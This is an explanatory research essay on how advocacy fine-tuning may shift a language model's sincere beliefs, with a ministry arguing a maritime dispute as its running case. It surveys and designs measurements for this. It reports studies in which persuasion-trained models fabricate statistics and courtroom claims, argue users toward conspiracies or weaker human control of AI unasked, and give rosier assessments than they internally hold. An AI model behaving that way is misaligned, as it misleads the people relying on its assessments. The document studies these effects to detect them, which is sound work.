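# Measuring drift in a language model's sincere beliefs after advocacy fine-tuning

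## What advocacy fine-tuning is and what it means for a model to believe something

Advocacy fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model, using material or rewards that make it argue for one side of a question. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage or answer a question. With a modest amount of extra training, a developer can make it much better at writing briefs for one client, party or government. This can become a problem when the developer also wants an honest assessment from the model.

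Suppose the foreign ministry of Country A is in a maritime dispute with Country B and trains a model to argue A's side. A diplomat asks the model for the strongest speech A can give at a regional summit. The minister, who has to decide whether to go to arbitration, then asks it how strong A's case really is. If the training has also affected how the model answers the minister's kind of question, the minister gets more advocacy, presented as a probability estimate, and may not notice.

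Diplomats already use AI for both kinds of work. The Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, a report addressed to the US State Department, lists speechwriting and detecting early signs of conflict among the things AI now does. The Republic of Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced the next stage of its Diplomatic AI project in *Ministry of Foreign Affairs Holds Kick-off Meeting for Phase 2* (2026). In November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, a special envoy of the Russian president, described how AI can help prepare for negotiations. APN's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026) quotes him as saying that one can ask an AI what an agreement might look like, then ask how to make it reflect the Russian position more fully and with better arguments. Dmitriev was talking about prompts, not training, but a ministry that makes the second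 request every day has an obvious reason to train a model to favor its position.

People who argue for a side tend to shift their own beliefs toward it. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) measured this at four international debating competitions, where organizers randomly assign debaters to a side and give them 15 minutes to prepare. The sample was 473 debaters from 58 countries, arguing 19 motions. Just before each debate, the researchers asked debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true, and paid them for accuracy. Each statement, if true, would help one side. The two sides' beliefs had matched at the start of the tournament, but after preparation they differed by 7.2 percentage points, with each side giving more credence to the facts that helped it. After an hour-long exchange of arguments, the gap was still 5.1 points. The gap was about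 half as large among experienced debaters, and a tenfold increase in the prize for accuracy had no clear effect. These results don't show that a language model behaves the same way, or how large any effect in one would be. The study's design is easier to apply to language models. It compares two groups that differ only in the side they have to argue, and at the online events it also included adjudicators with no side, whose average answer fell between those of the two groups.

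### How the training works

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two phases of training. In pre-training, the model receives the start of a passage and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Fine-tuning then turns the model into one that answers questions and holds a conversation. Advocacy fine-tuning is one more round of training after these two phases. The original model is the model just before this round, and the trained model is the one that results from it.

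The simplest method is supervised training on examples. The ministry collects prompts with the answers it wants, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token. A few hundred examples can be enough. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used 300 question-and-answer pairs per character to make Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, speak as a historical figure, and it then passed about 98% of the identity checks. The examples can also be plain documents. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 40,000 generated documents, such as articles and textbooks, that treated a false claim as established fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The implanted claims often behaved like genuine knowledge, though those that contradicted basic facts about the world stayed brittle. The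 kind of document the ministry uses matters, because a white paper that states A's version of history in a neutral voice looks a lot like those generated documents, while a speech is easily recognizable as a speech.

Preference training works from pairs of answers, one better and one worse. A common recipe, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the weights to raise the quantity

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^{+}\mid x)}{p_0(y^{+}\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(y^{-}\mid x)}{p_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]$$

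where x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, p the probability under the model in training and p₀ the probability under the model at the start. The constant β governs how closely the training holds the model to its starting point. So the preferred answer has to gain probability relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the yardstick. A lot depends on where the rejected answers come from. In one of the character-training methods that Sturgeon and colleagues tested, they were the model's own out-of-character replies. A ministry that copies this, with A's speeches as the preferred answers and the original model's balanced answers as the rejected ones, is training directly against the kind of answer the minister will later ask for.

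In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, a person or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score measures persuasiveness, training rewards whatever persuades the judge, which could include overstating the evidence.

The fourth term a reader will meet, the LoRA adapter (for low-rank adaptation), concerns where the changes go and is compatible with any of these methods. The developer leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W the model computes with

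$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where B and A are two thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension and α a scaling constant. With r = 64, the value Sturgeon and colleagues used for their supervised training, the addition to a matrix of 8,192 rows and columns has about 1 million numbers against the matrix's own 67 million. Taking the adapter off gives back the original model exactly, which makes before-and-after comparison easy. It also suggests a cheap safeguard: switch the adapter off whenever the minister wants an assessment. That works only as long as the two tasks stay apart, and it gives up anything useful the model learned in the same training. Small and removable does not mean shallow, either, since Slocum and colleagues implanted their false facts with LoRA.

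All of these methods score text. A speech for Country A gets the same score whether the model writes it only as advocacy or because it now rates A's case more highly, so we need to measure something like belief separately to find out which one the training caused.

### A working definition of sincere belief

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be the case or regarding it as true. Applying this definition to a language model requires criteria that can be checked. Here, a model sincerely believes a claim if it asserts the claim when asked for a straight assessment, maintains it when challenged, reasons from it, and represents it internally as true.

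Suppose the claim is that A's fishermen used a disputed reef before B's did. The model asserts the claim if it answers yes to a direct question that doesn't ask for advocacy. It keeps to the claim if it still answers yes after a user objects that many historians disagree. It reasons from the claim if its estimate of A's chances before a tribunal depends on the claim, even when the question doesn't mention the reef. It represents the claim as true if its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, resemble those for uncontroversially true statements. Slocum and colleagues use much the same tests to measure the "depth" of a belief. Advocacy training probably overwrites the answer to the direct question first, so it would be rash to rely on that answer alone.

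The behavioural half of the definition goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. One can predict what an alarm clock will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires and working out what a rational agent would do, though this third method is less useful for clocks. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, called the third method the intentional strategy. He argued that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if the strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour, whatever its internal workings.

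This can be put to the test. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, took 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, deducing who is the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked a model for 16 different outputs, among them stated probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets at given odds. From some of the answers they inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For a yes-or-no question j they assumed

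$$\text{log-odds}(\text{yes}) = a_j + b_j \cdot \text{log-odds}(z)$$

where log-odds means the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, so that 0 is an even chance. For highly capable models the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing gives 50%; weaker models did much worse. So for strong models "belief" earns its keep, at least on questions with two possible answers.

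The equation also helps describe the ministry's concern. If training has moved z, the probabilities, decisions and bets should all shift together. If it has moved only the constant a for one way of asking, the other answers should not change. Behaviour cannot always distinguish these cases, though, because a model that shades all its answers toward A by the same amount gives the same answers as a model whose z has moved.

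That is one reason to examine the model's internals as well, and Herrmann and Levinstein give others. Researchers can pay people for accurate forecasts to encourage them to report what they think, but a model cannot collect the money and may not be motivated by it. Researchers do, however, have complete access to a model's internal computations. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, all of them matters of degree. It should be accurate on questions the model should be able to answer; coherent, so that it does not represent both a statement and its negation as true; uniform across subjects; and used by the model in deciding what to write. They caution that researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts. The strength of A's legal claim is not a settled fact, so researchers cannot check the representation's accuracy on that question.

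They also decline to specify how a model's beliefs at one point in training should relate to its beliefs at another, but measuring drift does not require such a rule. Drift is the change in a measurement from the original model to the trained model, beyond the change in a control model. The control model is a copy of the original given the same amount of training on material that takes no side. Drift can make a model's views more or less accurate.

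### The objection that there is nothing there to measure

Some people think it is a mistake to describe language models in terms of belief. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words like "knows" and "believes" tempt people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. Herrmann and Levinstein quote and reject the argument behind this warning, that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. They reply that the argument confuses what a system was built to achieve with how it achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Predicting text well might likewise involve tracking what is true. This reply seems right, but it shows only that a model could track the truth, as Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge.

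The role-play version of the objection is a bigger problem for a ministry. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one account in which pre-training teaches a model many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful "Assistant". On this account, the straight assessment the minister gets is just what the Assistant character says, and advocacy fine-tuning may have changed that character or replaced it with another.

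Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether training a model to play a character changes what it represents as true. They used a truth probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, and scaled its scores so that the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. After supervised training on a historical character, scores for false claims from that character's era rose by only 0.05 in Llama 3.3 70B. A more thorough kind of character training raised them by 0.12. In a version of the model that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned, scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities and their perpetrators rose by 0.28. The researchers acknowledge that such probes may pick up something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Even so, the results suggest that some training mostly teaches a model to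 play a role, while other training also changes what it represents as true. We can't tell which applies to the ministry's model without measuring it.

Even if the objection is right and no model believes anything, the minister still asks the question and acts on the answer. If the trained model rates A's chances at arbitration higher than the original did, but is no better at matching what tribunals decide, A is worse off. Several researchers have set aside the question of whether models really have beliefs for this sort of reason. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, speaks of "quasi-beliefs". *MENTIS* (Saha, Raina and colleagues, 2026), which compares models before and after preference training, defines belief as a direction in a model's internal states that favours a given continuation, and explicitly does not claim that models have human-like mental states.

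The objection should change how one measures beliefs. If the answer belongs to a character, it may differ with the role, the language or the stated purpose of the question, so a single prompt samples only one character. Relatedly, Smolin and Wilder found that a model's inferred beliefs shifted meaningfully as it reasoned through a case, which suggests that a belief may belong to one conversation more than to the model as a whole.

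### What the training may have done

After advocacy fine-tuning, the ministry's model could be in any of these conditions:

- Nothing relevant has changed, and the model argues A's side on request but gives the same straight assessments as before.
- Its belief has changed, so that A's case comes out stronger in its answers, its reasoning and its internal representations.
- Its reporting has changed, so that it gives a rosier account of A's case while representing the same things as true as it did before.
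- It has stopped tying its claims to its beliefs, and sentences favourable to A come out whenever the dispute comes up, more or less regardless of what it represents as true.
- The training has damaged its general ability, and its assessments have become worse on all sorts of subjects, this dispute among them.

These conditions can occur together. General damage is the easiest to guard against. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) mixed ordinary trivia questions into their training data to limit it. The other conditions are easy to confuse, even for specialists. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model fine-tuned to call the sky green may be lying, may have come to believe it, or may have picked up a reflex with no sense of asserting anything false. They surveyed seven families of openly available models that other researchers had trained to hide something. In most families,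 they found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Some published results on lying may therefore come from models that had no contrary belief left to conceal.

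## What training for persuasion has been found to change

Several research teams have trained models to persuade and then checked what else changed. Most checked the claims a model makes while persuading someone. Fewer looked at what it does when nobody has asked it to persuade, as in the minister's case, and there is even less evidence on models trained to argue for a country.

### More persuasive, less accurate

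The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports three survey experiments with 76,977 adults, covering 707 political issues in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to move them toward a set position, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

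The researchers tried two ways of making a finished model more persuasive. One was supervised training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other used a separate reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one predicted to be most persuasive. The researchers also tested eight prompts, and in one they told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence.

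To check accuracy, the study used GPT-4o to extract every checkable claim from the models' messages, 466,769 in all. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 to 100, and claims scoring above 50 counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also rated the claims in 198 messages. Their average ratings agreed well with GPT-4o's, with a correlation of 0.84, but all 198 messages came from a single model.

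Overall, 81% of claims counted as accurate. The table shows what each change did to persuasion and to that share, in percentage points.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims | New weights in the persuading model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model picks the reply (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 | No |
| Supervised training on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 | Yes |
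| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 | Yes, from OpenAI's own training |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.29 on average, against a basic prompt | −16 for the newer GPT-4o; −14 and −10 for GPT-4.5 in two experiments | No |

The reward model and the prompt don't change the persuading model's weights, so the falls in accuracy they cause can't come from a change in what the model believes. The same model makes more false claims when someone selects its most persuasive replies or tells it to argue from facts. Supervised training is the only method here that trained the weights on persuasive material, and it made the models more accurate. One possible reason is that many of the training conversations came from GPT-4o, so the Llama models were copying a better-informed model. The newer GPT-4o has different weights and is much less accurate than the older version,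 but the researchers couldn't see how OpenAI trained it, and persuasion may not have been the aim.

The false claims look more like a by-product of making many claims than a persuasive technique. Models were most persuasive when they filled conversations with checkable claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told Llama 3.1 405B to make things up, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points and persuasion did not improve. The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and method produced 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, or about seven. The average was 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about one.

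In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), supervised training on persuasive data made a misaligned model more persuasive, increasing the attitude change it produced by 0.30 standard deviations. The researchers had not preregistered this experiment.

### Training to win votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the election task, the model read a real candidate's biography and was told to write a one-paragraph speech that was as compelling as possible while staying faithful to the biography. GPT-4o-mini played 20 voters with short life stories, and each voter chose between two speeches. The simpler of two methods trained the model on the speech that most voters preferred. The other method also trained it to predict what the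 voters thought of the speeches.

The paper's headline result is a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation, but the two numbers come from different models. Llama, trained with the voters' thoughts, beat its untrained version 54.9% of the time. Qwen, trained by the simpler method, produced 22.3% more disinformation and gained 2.4 points in vote share. Combining the two models' results doesn't exaggerate the trade-off, since Llama's disinformation rose by even more, 26.2%. But these are relative increases from a low base. For Qwen, the share of speeches with disinformation rose from 5.70% to 6.97%, or about 13 more speeches in every thousand.

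"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o labelled a speech as disinformation if it contained numbers, statistics or other quantitative claims that were not in the prompt. This rule would include a correct figure that the model happened to remember but exclude a false claim without a number. El and Zou labelled 20 speeches by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 18, so GPT-4o seems to apply the rule properly.

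The result also depends on who the voters are. El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The vote gains were somewhat larger than before, and the average change in disinformation was zero. Populist language, such as promises to "take back" something, rose with both kinds of audience, by about 10% and 19% on average. So competition for votes reliably changed the models' rhetoric in these simulations, but its effect on invented numbers is less certain.

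*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports a larger effect on fabrication. Reinforcement learning on courtroom persuasion raised the number of fabricated claims from about one per game to more than six.

None of this shows what the models would say in a straight assessment. A model that invents a statistic for a campaign speech might well say the statistic isn't real if someone asked. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training for user satisfaction made a model's claims follow the truth less closely without making its internal beliefs more confused. If the ministry's model starts inventing precedents in its speeches, that is a good reason to check its assessments, but the speeches alone can't show whether the assessments have changed.

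### Taking sides unasked

A model trained to persuade may also start persuading when nobody asked it to. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on 1,014 truthful, harmless arguments about unpolarized topics, after removing 280 that used deception from the original collection. They then tested the model on 600 claims. In each test, a simulated user expressed doubt about a claim, the instructions did not mention persuasion, and another language model judged whether the reply tried to convince the user of the claim.

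The share of replies that did so rose from 23% to 59% for conspiracy theories, from 59% to 72% for harmless matters of opinion, from 25% to 33% for claims in favour of weakening human control over AI, and from 0% to 4% for plainly harmful claims. It barely changed on controversial subjects, going from 78% to 77%. The original model usually set out more than one view, while the trained model often picked one and argued for it.

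The model may have learned to disagree with whoever was talking rather than come to believe in conspiracies. The simulated user always doubted the claim, so either change would produce a high score. In one published example that suggests the model had learned to disagree, a user says that kidnapping and torture are wrong, and the trained model calls this perspective "deeply troubling" before looking for exceptions. Testing with users who believe the claim as well as users who doubt it would help to separate the two explanations. The scoring also did not count attempts to argue a user out of a claim, and the experiment covered only one small model and one dataset.

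Even so, the result suggests that clean data may not keep advocacy out of the assessments. Training on true arguments about innocuous subjects still made the model less likely to give a balanced answer. The minister could ask a neutral question and get a one-sided case for Country A, even if the ministry had checked every sentence in the training material.

### Beliefs that carry over to other roles

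The experiment by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, comes closest to instilling a belief through a manner of speaking, in this case a belief about the self. It started from Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, which holds that a core belief such as being incapable shapes how people react, what they notice, how they explain events and whether they try. The researchers trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on about 340 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each training set expressed one of six core beliefs: being worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, incapable or capable. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

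The test was a questionnaire by clinicians with 96 situations and six possible replies to each, one for every core belief. The researchers did not ask the model to write anything. For each reply they computed

$$\text{score}=\frac{\log(\text{probability of the whole reply, given the situation})}{\text{number of tokens in the reply}}$$

Dividing by the length keeps short replies from winning automatically. The reply with the highest score counted as the model's choice.

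All ten models moved toward the belief they had been trained on when asked five kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as why an event happened or what the person does next. The share of replies expressing that belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points from 16.7%, the level expected by chance. The training had cast the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. When the researchers removed that role or replaced it with the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, 44 to 88% of the shift remained.

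The training also changed behaviour on unrelated tasks. Models trained on reactions from the "incapable" belief chose "I don't know" more often on factual questions, and 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" models on questions that both could answer. Without that option, the two groups got about equally many questions right, so the training had left their knowledge roughly intact but changed whether they reported it. A ministry's model could plausibly do something similar by calling the evidence "inconclusive" wherever A's case is weak, which a test that only counts false statements would miss.

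Wu and colleagues also trained copies of three of the ten models on emotionally neutral replies to the same events. These copies chose the "worthy" replies 14 to 24 points more often than the untrained models did, and training on the "worthy" belief added only another 5 to 17 points. This bears on how the ministry should train and test its model, because without the neutral copies, much of the effect of ordinary fine-tuning would have looked like a new belief.

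The researchers also varied how they presented the training sentences. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the reported thoughts of a man called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Labelling A's speeches as somebody else's words would therefore probably reduce any drift but not prevent it.

It is hard to say how far this carries over to a maritime dispute. Wu and colleagues use "belief" for a pattern of responses and claim nothing about experience. Part of the effect also seems to be a general preference for certain replies. After they subtracted the score each reply got after a neutral opening, only 6.1 points of the shift remained in Llama 3.1 8B, and that remainder was not specific to the trained belief. They did not test how the models respond to contrary evidence. A language model has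 no obvious evidence about whether it is lovable, but its training data probably includes a good deal about who fished where. Claims with that kind of support may be harder to change, which is consistent with the small probe shifts that Sturgeon and colleagues found after supervised training on historical characters.

### The state of the direct evidence

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have applied several measures of belief to a model fine-tuned to argue for a country, government or party. Researchers have either trained models on political material and measured only their answers, or trained them on something else and measured belief in several ways.

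The closest national case involves further pre-training instead of fine-tuning. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, showed that media scripted and curated by the Chinese state appears in language models' training data, then further trained an open model on such material. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, cites the work as evidence that this training can shift a model's responses. Waight and colleagues also compared countries and found that models are more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom, though this result is a correlation. The minister would notice a shift in responses first, but it could come from a change in what the model reports as easily as from a change in what it believes.

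The best-designed comparison of political fine-tuning is in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* by Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026). They wrote 200 questions about economics and had another model answer each one from the right, from the left and in a balanced way, in dry academic prose. Then they fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, using the balanced copy as a control. The right-leaning copy moved right and the left-leaning copy moved left on most of the other subjects they tested, including criminal justice and the environment. Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt shifted its answers in the same direction, but much less. The fine-tuned copies scored within one point of the original on a test of school mathematics, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the shifts.

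Advocacy training on either side raised GPT-4.1's score on prompts that probe for hard-left views, where a higher score means more extreme content. The model scored 0.11 before training, while the left-leaning copy scored 0.37 and the right-leaning copy scored 0.31. A good part of the increase therefore had little to do with the side the model had trained on, which training only one copy would not have revealed.

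Graham and colleagues measured political lean, mostly using a language model as judge. Political lean is a poor measure of belief about facts, because much of it consists of values and emphasis. A model can sound more sympathetic to Country A and still give the same probability that a tribunal will rule for Country B.

Two recent studies combined several measures and got different results. *Social Priors* (2026) fine-tuned models on generated documents that described the people who use AI as either well-meaning or hostile. The models' stated views and internal representations both moved toward the documents' claims, with a truth probe scoring those claims as truer than the competing ones.

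In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, then tested it on new questions from the same subjects. Three measures of its beliefs disagreed. The model gave wrong answers when it wrote freely, but its probabilities still favoured the true answer when it had to choose between written options. The truth probe separated wrong answers from true ones less clearly than before the training. Someone with only one of these measurements could have concluded either that the model had changed its mind or that it hadn't, depending on the measurement. When the training was in mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions also rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers got more wrong.

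The same researchers then implanted single false facts about current events in two ways. For one dataset, the model that wrote the training text had instructions to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. For the other, it had a description of a world in which the fact was true, with consequences that followed from it. After training on either dataset, models asserted the false fact. To see what they represented internally, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues computed

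$$\text{surviving belief}=\frac{\text{mean probe score of true versions}-\text{mean probe score of false versions}}{\text{standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts}}$$

A positive value means that the model still represents the true version as truer. Most models ended up below zero with the coherent world, but with the bare instruction they more often still represented the true version as truer, even though they gave false answers. If advocacy works the same way, which nobody has tested, the ministry's white papers are more likely than its speeches to change what the model represents as true.

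## Choosing baselines, control models and questions

Almost any fine-tuning changes a model's answers, including its answers to political questions. If the ministry asks its model the same questions before and after training, it therefore can't assume that A's speeches and white papers caused the differences it finds.

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, studied this with a popular online questionnaire of 62 statements, such as "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong". The answers give a social score and an economic score, each from −10 to +10. The researchers fine-tuned four small open models on eight datasets each. The datasets formed four pairs of one political and one neutral dataset, for example news articles and film reviews, or political question sessions and mathematics problems. With different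 prompts and settings, this produced 2,693 test results.

The neutral data moved the scores about as often as the political data did. Across both scores, the shift from the original model was statistically significant in 26 of 32 cases with neutral data and 24 of 32 with political data. Training on summaries of scientific papers moved Mistral's economic score by 4.28 points, while summaries of political news moved it by 2.36 points in the same direction. Without the neutral comparison, a researcher would probably have attributed the entire 2.36-point shift to the political content of the news.

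Kamal and colleagues conclude that the political content of the data made no distinct difference. That holds for how often the scores moved, but less for where they ended up. Gemma's social score moved by 0.35 points after training on film reviews and by 2.00 points in the opposite direction after training on news articles. Most of the political data didn't argue for one side, so the study doesn't measure the effect of one-sided material. It does show that comparing scores before and after training can't isolate that effect.

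*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) avoids this problem by using a fine-tuned copy as the reference. The paper studies how training on harmful medical advice changes Qwen3.5-9B, so the reference is a copy trained on correct answers to the same 6,000 questions. That copy refused 78.6% of harmful requests, while the original model refused 87.1%. The test had only 35 requests, so this gap could be noise, but it could also be an effect of fine-tuning unrelated to harmful advice.

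### The four models

The ministry needs four models: the original, the trained model, a control model and an opposite-side model. The opposite-side model is a copy of the original trained in the same way to argue for Country B.

An experiment on sports teams illustrates why it is worth training a second model on the opposite side. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to favour teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states, with about 100 examples each. Terry then asked both copies to rate their support for various political positions from 0 to 9, expecting the Southern copy to be more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. On many of the nine questions, both copies' ratings differed substantially from the original model's, but in similar ways. For example,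 both gave higher ratings than the original to their support for abortion and for the right to bear arms. With only the Southern copy, Terry could have taken its increased support for gun rights as confirmation of the hypothesis.

All three fine-tuned copies should get the same amount of training with the same settings. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the number of training tokens affected the models' measured behaviour, so the researchers held that number fixed across runs. The training content should also match as closely as possible. Graham and colleagues had another model write the right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to each economics question in a single reply, so that the answers differed only in slant. The ministry could do the same, with one answer for A, one for B and one that takes no side. A control model trained on balanced accounts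 of the dispute learns its names, dates and documents, just as a model trained to advocate does. If the ministry trained the control on fisheries reports instead, it would count any effect of that familiarity as drift.

The models also need the same settings when they answer. Many models can reason at length before answering, which can hide the effects of training. Kaplan tested a copy of Qwen whose training included medical answers, three quarters of them harmful, using questions about whether it would turn down resources it didn't need. With the same weights, its rate of acceptable answers was 1.2 points below the reference copy's with reasoning on, which is within the noise, and 30.4 points below with reasoning off. The ministry should test both ways, even if the minister only uses one.

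### Two ways to calculate drift

Suppose the ministry puts the same questions to all four models, each with two possible answers, one of which favours Country A. For each question it takes the log-odds of that answer, so that a positive number favours A and a negative one favours B. These are the averages, which are invented:

| Model | Average log-odds for Country A | Equivalent probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
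| Original | +0.10 | 52% |
| Trained, for A | +0.90 | 71% |
| Control | +0.20 | 55% |
| Opposite-side, for B | −0.50 | 38% |

The control comparison takes the change in the trained model and subtracts the change in the control model:

$$(0.90-0.10)-(0.20-0.10)=0.70$$

The original model's 0.10 cancels out, so this is the same as 0.90 − 0.20. The ministry should still test the original model, because otherwise it wouldn't know that fine-tuning without a side to argue had moved the answers by 0.10.

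The two-advocate comparison takes half the gap between the trained model and the opposite-side model:

$$\frac{0.90-(-0.50)}{2}=\frac{0.90+0.50}{2}=0.70$$

To see what each calculation removes, suppose that the effects of training simply add up:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{control}&=o+g\\ \text{trained}&=o+g+v+s_A\\ \text{opposite-side}&=o+g+v-s_B\end{aligned}$$

Here o is the original model's average, g is the effect of further training in general, v is the effect of learning to argue for a side, regardless of which, and s_A and s_B are the pulls toward A and B. The control comparison removes g and leaves v + s_A. The two-advocate comparison removes both g and v but leaves the average of the two pulls, (s_A + s_B)/2, instead of the pull toward A alone.

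The results agree in the example because the midpoint between the two advocates, (0.90 − 0.50)/2 = 0.20, equals the control model's average. If the midpoint were well above the control, learning to argue for either side might be pushing answers toward A, perhaps because advocates say yes more often and yes usually favours A. Alternatively, A's material might shift answers more than B's, or the control material might have an unnoticed lean toward B. The averages can't distinguish these explanations, but the ministry can reword its questions so that yes favours A only half the time, and it can ask outsiders to check the control material for a lean.

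Graham and colleagues' results contain such a disagreement. The table shows each copy's average shift from the original GPT-4.1 on ten subjects outside economics, as scored by four judge models. The scale runs from 0 (right) to 1 (left), so a negative shift is a move to the right.

| Judge | Right-leaning copy | Left-leaning copy | Balanced copy | Right-leaning minus balanced | Half the gap between right and left |
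| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | −0.14 | +0.24 | −0.03 | −0.11 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.21 | +0.15 | −0.02 | −0.19 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.20 | +0.22 | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0.21 |

With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the right-leaning copy drifted by 0.15 on the control comparison and by 0.20 on the two-advocate comparison. The two advocates had moved equally far, so the difference between these results comes from the balanced copy, which had moved 0.05 to the right. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications relative to GPT-4.1's usual answers. The choice of judge also affects the control comparison, which ranges from 0.11 to 0.19, more than the two-advocate comparison, which ranges from 0.18 to 0.21. If a judge places both advocates too far to the left by the same amount,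 the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

I would still make the control comparison the ministry's main result, because the minister will use the trained model, not an average of two advocates. If training pushes that model's answers toward A, the minister gets distorted answers, even if the shift comes simply from learning to argue.

### Which questions to ask

An average over every question can hide drift. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found clear shifts on two of seven kinds of behaviour while the overall score didn't change. The ministry should therefore sort its questions into groups and report each group separately.

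| Group | Example | What drift would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims argued in training | Did A's fishermen use the reef before B's? | The model repeats its training material in its assessments |
| Related claims never argued | Did A's navy chart the strait before B's? | The effect extends to the rest of A's case |
| Distant facts | Is A's wheat harvest larger than B's? | The model favours A in general, or training has damaged its knowledge |
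| Value questions without a factual answer | Should historical use count for more than distance from the coast? | The model's priorities have changed, which is not a factual error |
| Forecasts | Will the tribunal accept jurisdiction by the end of next year? | The model's expectations have changed, and events will show whether they are worse |

The control model has to answer every group of questions, including the forecasts, because ordinary fine-tuning can also worsen a model's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

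Drift should usually be smaller on topics further from the training material, though it may not reach zero. The right-leaning copy of GPT-4.1 moved by 0.32 on criminal justice, 0.13 on cultural taste and 0.05 on leisure. Graham and colleagues also included questions that should have no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. The right-leaning copy moved by 0.02 on these questions, the left-leaning copy by 0.05 and the balanced copy not at all. A large shift on A's wheat harvest would be a bad sign, because the ministry never meant to teach the model anything about wheat.

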